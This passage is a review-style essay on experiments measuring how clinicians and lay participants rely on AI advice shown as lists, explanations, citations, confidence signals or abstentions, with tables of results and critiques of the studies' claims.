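Doctors draw up differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early, so it is surprising that participants who saw a list of five diagnoses agreed so often with wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list creates an illusion of completeness. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams that set out the ways a system can fail, which suggests that people who see more named possibilities are less likely to think of missing ones. This may be only part of the explanation, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down its list.

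An experiment on treatment offers some support for the idea that simpler advice is easier to resist. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. The advice came from a program that compared each patient with similar past patients, not from a language model. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the program's advice.

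| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was poor in these cases, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. When the recommendation was weak, they often chose a plan close to it, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs. Physicians who saw several options were more likely to pick one of them, whether the options were good or bad. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

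The evidence for single recommendations is weaker than the table may suggest. They led to significantly better decisions than options to avoid, but weren't significantly better than options to consider or no AI. Doctors can also compromise on a treatment plan, for example by giving half of the recommended fluid, but they usually can't compromise on a diagnosis such as pneumonia. This may be why a single piece of bad advice did so much more harm in Jabbour's experiment.

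A list can offer alternatives to an answer without giving any reason to doubt it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations that do give such reasons. The participants were high school graduates, not clinicians. They judged an AI's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

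| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation of why it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, and worst when they saw only arguments in favour. Yet they called those one-sided explanations helpful in 83% of responses, more often than any other kind. Physicians may react similarly. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which language-model explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

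People who saw a chain of thought accepted far more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy equalled that of the group who saw two-sided arguments. These figures don't fully support the abstract, where Palod and colleagues describe chains of thought as persuasive but not informative, and two-sided arguments as the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

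The paper also measures "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations, 41.9% for chains of thought and 40.9% for two-sided arguments. Yet the paper reports that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increased it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are a promising format for clinicians to try, but this experiment is not strong evidence that they work.

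### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A cited source should be the easiest kind of explanation for a doctor to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when doctors check such sources. They built CORA, a chatbot that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it uses. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions.

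The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and judged whether each passage supported the answer. They were told to do this whether or not they thought the answer was right. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The researchers used the physicians' first and final answers to calculate RAIR (how often they corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right) and RSR (how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong).

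The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so the physicians did not follow CORA blindly. But the results differed sharply depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
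|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: corrected the answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians gave up 65% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected 77% of their wrong answers after right advice. These rates are close, so physicians had lost most of their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Without apparent support, they almost never gave up a right answer, but they also ignored most of CORA's corrections.

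It was reasonable for the physicians to be influenced by the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others. The table suggests that physicians deferred to CORA too little overall. In the 219 disagreements it covers where either the physician or CORA was right, the physicians ended up with the right answer 141 times, but would have had it 171 times if they had always followed CORA.

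That is not a good argument for following such a system blindly in a clinic, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original collection. The guidelines may not cover a real patient's problem.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 23 and 25 decisions, so their uncertainty ranges are wide (17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it). But the ranges don't overlap, which means chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

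It is hard to tell whether supportive citations caused physicians to switch to CORA's answer. The researchers didn't randomly assign supportive citations, and the physicians judged the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her first answer might have been more willing to read a vague passage as support for CORA's, in which case her doubt would explain both the rating and the change of answer. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study also can't show whether citations made physicians better or worse at rejecting wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they also write that displaying citations "made an incorrect answer look grounded", which implies a causal effect.

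Their explanation is still plausible. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is right. Suppose the imaginary hospital's dosing tool recommends the full dose of a blood thinner for a man with an irregular heartbeat and kidney disease. It cites a guideline that gives this dose for an irregular heartbeat, but the instruction to reduce the dose in kidney disease is on another page. The doctor opens the link, finds the same drug, condition and dose, and concludes that the source supports the advice.

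The study may even understate the problem, because every physician had to rate each cited passage before giving a final answer. On a busy ward, a doctor might notice a link without opening it. On the other hand, the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and a doctor who can see that a source is out of date has an extra reason to reject it.

### What the doctor can check

Much of the disagreement between these studies can be explained by what each explanation lets a reader check. A heat map leaves the interpretation to the doctor. A chain of thought may name a feature that a radiologist can look for on the scan. A citation makes it easy to check whether the answer matches the source, but the doctor also needs to know whether the answer suits the patient. Arguments against an answer can point the doctor to the fact that would prove it wrong. For the man with kidney disease,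 the objection "this dose assumes normal kidney function" would be more useful than a link to the guideline.

An explanation is therefore most likely to help a doctor reject wrong advice if it draws attention to a conflict with the case that she can confirm faster than she could solve the whole case herself. None of these experiments tested this directly.

Expertise also affects what a reader can check. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it.

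| Participant's view of the problem | Accuracy with the answer only | Accuracy with arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did better without the arguments, perhaps because the arguments made them doubt a sound judgement. The arguments seem to have helped most when people knew enough to follow them but not enough to solve the problem quickly. These subgroups are small, and the participants sorted themselves into them, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds in medicine, a two-sided explanation might help a family doctor with an unusual rash more than it would help a dermatologist.

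*What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research in which non-specialist clinicians were especially likely to accept incorrect AI recommendations. But Chanda's participants worked in dermatology and still gave up right answers about skin disease. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists working on cases from their own subspecialty did significantly better with a chain of thought than with no AI, but not with a list, so the format mattered to specialists too. The physicians in Pakistan had a different kind of expertise, from a course that taught them that language models make mistakes. To reject a particular recommendation, though, they still had to recognise what was wrong with it for that patient.

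A doctor's expertise helps least when the doctor and the AI are both wrong. *What's the Difference?* describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, the agreement reinforced the mistake, which the researchers call false confirmation. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect. RAIR and RSR leave out cases where both are wrong, but the totals that Chanda and colleagues report let us count them. The physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions. None of those 44 physician answers became right after the physician read the cited evidence.

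Chanda and colleagues propose that software should indicate whether a source establishes an answer or only covers the same subject, and should require an explicit check before a doctor changes her answer. They also describe an experiment to test whether citations themselves mislead doctors. Researchers would pair right and wrong recommendations with passages that support them, passages that only cover the same topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages. If doctors gave up more right answers after seeing an on-topic passage than after seeing none, that would show that the citations misled them.

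## Do confidence signals help clinicians decide when to rely on a model?

A confidence signal can help a doctor decide which answers to check, though it can't show her what is wrong with them. If she doesn't have time to check them all, she can check the ones most likely to be wrong and accept the rest.

Suppose a model gives a doctor 100 answers in a week, and 20 of them are wrong. She has time either to skim all 100 and find 8 of the mistakes, or to check 30 thoroughly and find every mistake among them. If a signal marks 30 answers as low-confidence, she checks only those.

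| What the doctor does | Mistakes among the 30 low-confidence answers | Mistakes among the 70 high-confidence answers | Mistakes she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims everything, with no signal | – | – | 12 |
| Uses a signal that separates right from wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses a signal that doesn't separate them | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The uninformative signal is worse than none because she would have found just as many mistakes by checking 30 answers at random, and the signal gave her a reason to skip the other 70. Confident errors do the most harm because she doesn't check them. Even with the good signal, she misses all five, although she would probably have noticed two by skimming.

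Citations can act as an unintended confidence signal, as they seem to have done in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues.

The table also assumes that the doctor recognises a mistake when she checks, which isn't always true.

### When people and the model struggle with the same cases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, the workers guessed first and then chose between their guess and an AI's prediction. Half also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

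The confidence figures had the intended effect on trust, which the researchers measured by how often people switched to the AI's prediction. People who saw the figures switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. But the figures did not make people's final answers more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had little to gain by switching. When it wasn't, their own guesses were no better than the AI's. Overall, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

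A doctor may be in a better position, because she can examine the patient or order another test. Zhang and colleagues tried to create a similar advantage by telling some participants the person's marital status, which the AI didn't have. This made no significant difference to accuracy, perhaps because one extra fact wasn't enough.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The same team ran the earlier experiment with physicians in Pakistan. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

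One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a two-part nudge, which the trial's registry entry describes. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation below had a numerical rating and a coloured light. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour. The examples in this table assume a benchmark accuracy of 85%.

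| Light | Average rating | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | 60%, 70% and 80%, average 70% |
| Orange | Above the benchmark accuracy but below 100% | 86%, 90% and 94%, average 90% |
| Green | 100% | 100% from all three models |

Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 11.6 points, so the nudge may have prevented much of that drop. The comparison is rough because the earlier trial used GPT-4o and the new estimate is imprecise.

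The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much came from the three flawed recommendations, or whether red and orange lights also made physicians doubt good advice.

The trial also can't show which part of the nudge worked. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, an overall accuracy figure did little to help people tell good advice from bad, so the traffic light may have mattered more. Researchers could find out by giving each part to a separate group.

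The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in a hospital, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that ChatGPT makes itself. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three raters, and it might fail to flag its own mistakes. If all three models shared a mistake, the physician would see a green light next to wrong advice.

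### Recognising uncertainty without resolving it

Researchers have also tested ConfiDx, a version of Llama 3.1 that they trained to recognise and explain uncertain diagnoses. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, medical experts assessed 200 cases with and without ConfiDx. With it, they were 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate.

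This is surprising, because disagreement with ConfiDx was a good warning sign.

| | Expert's first diagnosis right | Expert's first diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ConfiDx agreed | 148 | 10 |
| ConfiDx disagreed | 14 | 28 |

The experts were wrong in 67% of the cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them and 6% of those where it agreed. If they had looked again at only the 42 disputed cases, they would have reconsidered 28 of their 38 mistakes. But they would still have had to find the right diagnosis, and ConfiDx's alternative may often have been wrong too, since it was less accurate than the experts when it worked alone.

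Experiments like these two are rare. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) cites a systematic review which concluded that researchers had barely investigated whether uncertainty estimates help clinicians who work with AI. Most of the other evidence comes from programs that analyse medical images or predict a few specific conditions, not from language models.

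### Confidence scores on medical images

In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists' average trust was 6.95 for the program's high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for its low-confidence ones. Explanations raised trust in the same study, so the ratings could change, but they didn't vary with the program's confidence. A dermatologist who trusts both kinds of prediction equally has no reason to check the low-confidence ones more carefully.

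In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that clinicians did respond to low AI confidence. Twenty-eight American clinicians, most of them radiologists, judged whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnoses, and then with its probabilities as well. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it slightly less than when they saw no probabilities (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it less and took longer to decide.

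The abstract also claims that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. The results don't support the claim about trust, because the increase was only 0.10 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.169).

The claim about accuracy may rest on a misprint. Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). The high- and low-confidence estimates are about equally precise for every other outcome in the study, so the larger fall should have the smaller p-value. The two p-values have probably been swapped. If so, high confidence did not measurably reduce accuracy, and clinicians did worse on low-confidence images, perhaps only because those images were harder. The fixed order of the stages also makes it hard to separate the effect of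 the probabilities from the effects of practice or tiredness.

An uncertainty score doesn't always prevent over-reliance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a score next to a program's classification of each blood cell. They still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody measured how often they would have agreed without the score, so the score may have helped somewhat.

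### How radiologists combine a probability with their own opinion

The largest of these image studies suggests that doctors have trouble using even informative probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without a program's probabilities. The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the program's, but on average became no more accurate.

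The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better when the program predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its probability was in the uncertain middle range. Someone who reasoned perfectly would not expect extra information to worsen her performance, because she could ignore it.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs, which in simplified form is

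$$
\log O_{\text{new}}=d\,\log O_{\text{own}}+b\,\log L_{\text{AI}}.
$$

Here $O_{\text{own}}$ is the radiologist's odds of an abnormality before seeing the program's output, and $O_{\text{new}}$ is her odds afterwards. $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the strength of the program's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its output would be with the abnormality than without it. The weights $b$ and $d$ should both be 1, and $L_{\text{AI}}$ should include only what the program adds to what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the program's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

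Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist thinks one patient has a 5% chance of having it, and a program estimates 50%. The program's estimate multiplies the base-rate odds by 9, so if she treated it as independent evidence, she would raise her own estimate to 32%. But the program may be responding to a faint shadow that she has already examined and judged harmless. Its output might then justify only doubling her odds, to a probability of about 10%, and 32% would be much too high because it counts the shadow twice. Giving the program less weight would reduce this error but might not eliminate it.

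Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists get better at combining the program's output with their own judgment, most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. Software would then use the program's confidence to assign cases, instead of radiologists using it to interpret them. This conclusion may not apply to language models, which can give reasons and sources as well as a probability. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the program's output beforehand, so a brief introduction is probably not enough to prevent these mistakes.

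### When the model declines to answer

Another way to use confidence is to hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians, using a program that predicts the causes of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the program's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to be wrong.

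The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions the software would withhold, so it withheld every wrong one. It also withheld a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the withheld predictions. A real confidence signal is unlikely to be this accurate, so this was close to a best case for abstention.

On the decisions where the program was likely to mislead them, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the predictions were hidden, their accuracy only partly recovered, and they left significantly more conditions untreated than without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may be more harmful than overtreating it.

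The clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent. If the program rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a doctor might treat the heart failure and stop looking, although the program has given no evidence against pneumonia. Everyone in this group had ticked a box to confirm that the condition could be present or absent when the program deferred, so a line of instructions may not prevent the mistake.

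Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention in simulations that assume doctors will decide as they would without AI when the model abstains. Jabbour's experiment shows that this assumption can be wrong. A hospital that sets its dosing tool not to answer when it is uncertain should therefore check what doctors do in those cases, as well as how accurate the tool's answers are when it does respond.

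### Hedges and prediction sets

There seem to be no published experiments on how clinicians' decisions change when a language model hedges in words. Radiologists use phrases such as "probably" and "may represent" in their reports, and these influence whether patients have more tests. They so have practice interpreting a colleague's doubts, but a model's "probably" may be right more or less often than a colleague's. The hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues tested members of the public, who had less medical knowledge to rely on than clinicians do.

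Prediction sets, the lists that conformal prediction produces, have also not been tested clinically. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that researchers don't clearly understand how these lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. A list's length could be a useful signal, since a doctor who sees four possible diagnoses has more reason to investigate than one who sees a single diagnosis.

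The earlier experiments with ordinary lists suggest a risk that doctors will consider only the options they are shown. A doctor who did this with a 90% prediction set would be wrong about every patient whose diagnosis the set left out, which could be as many as one in ten.
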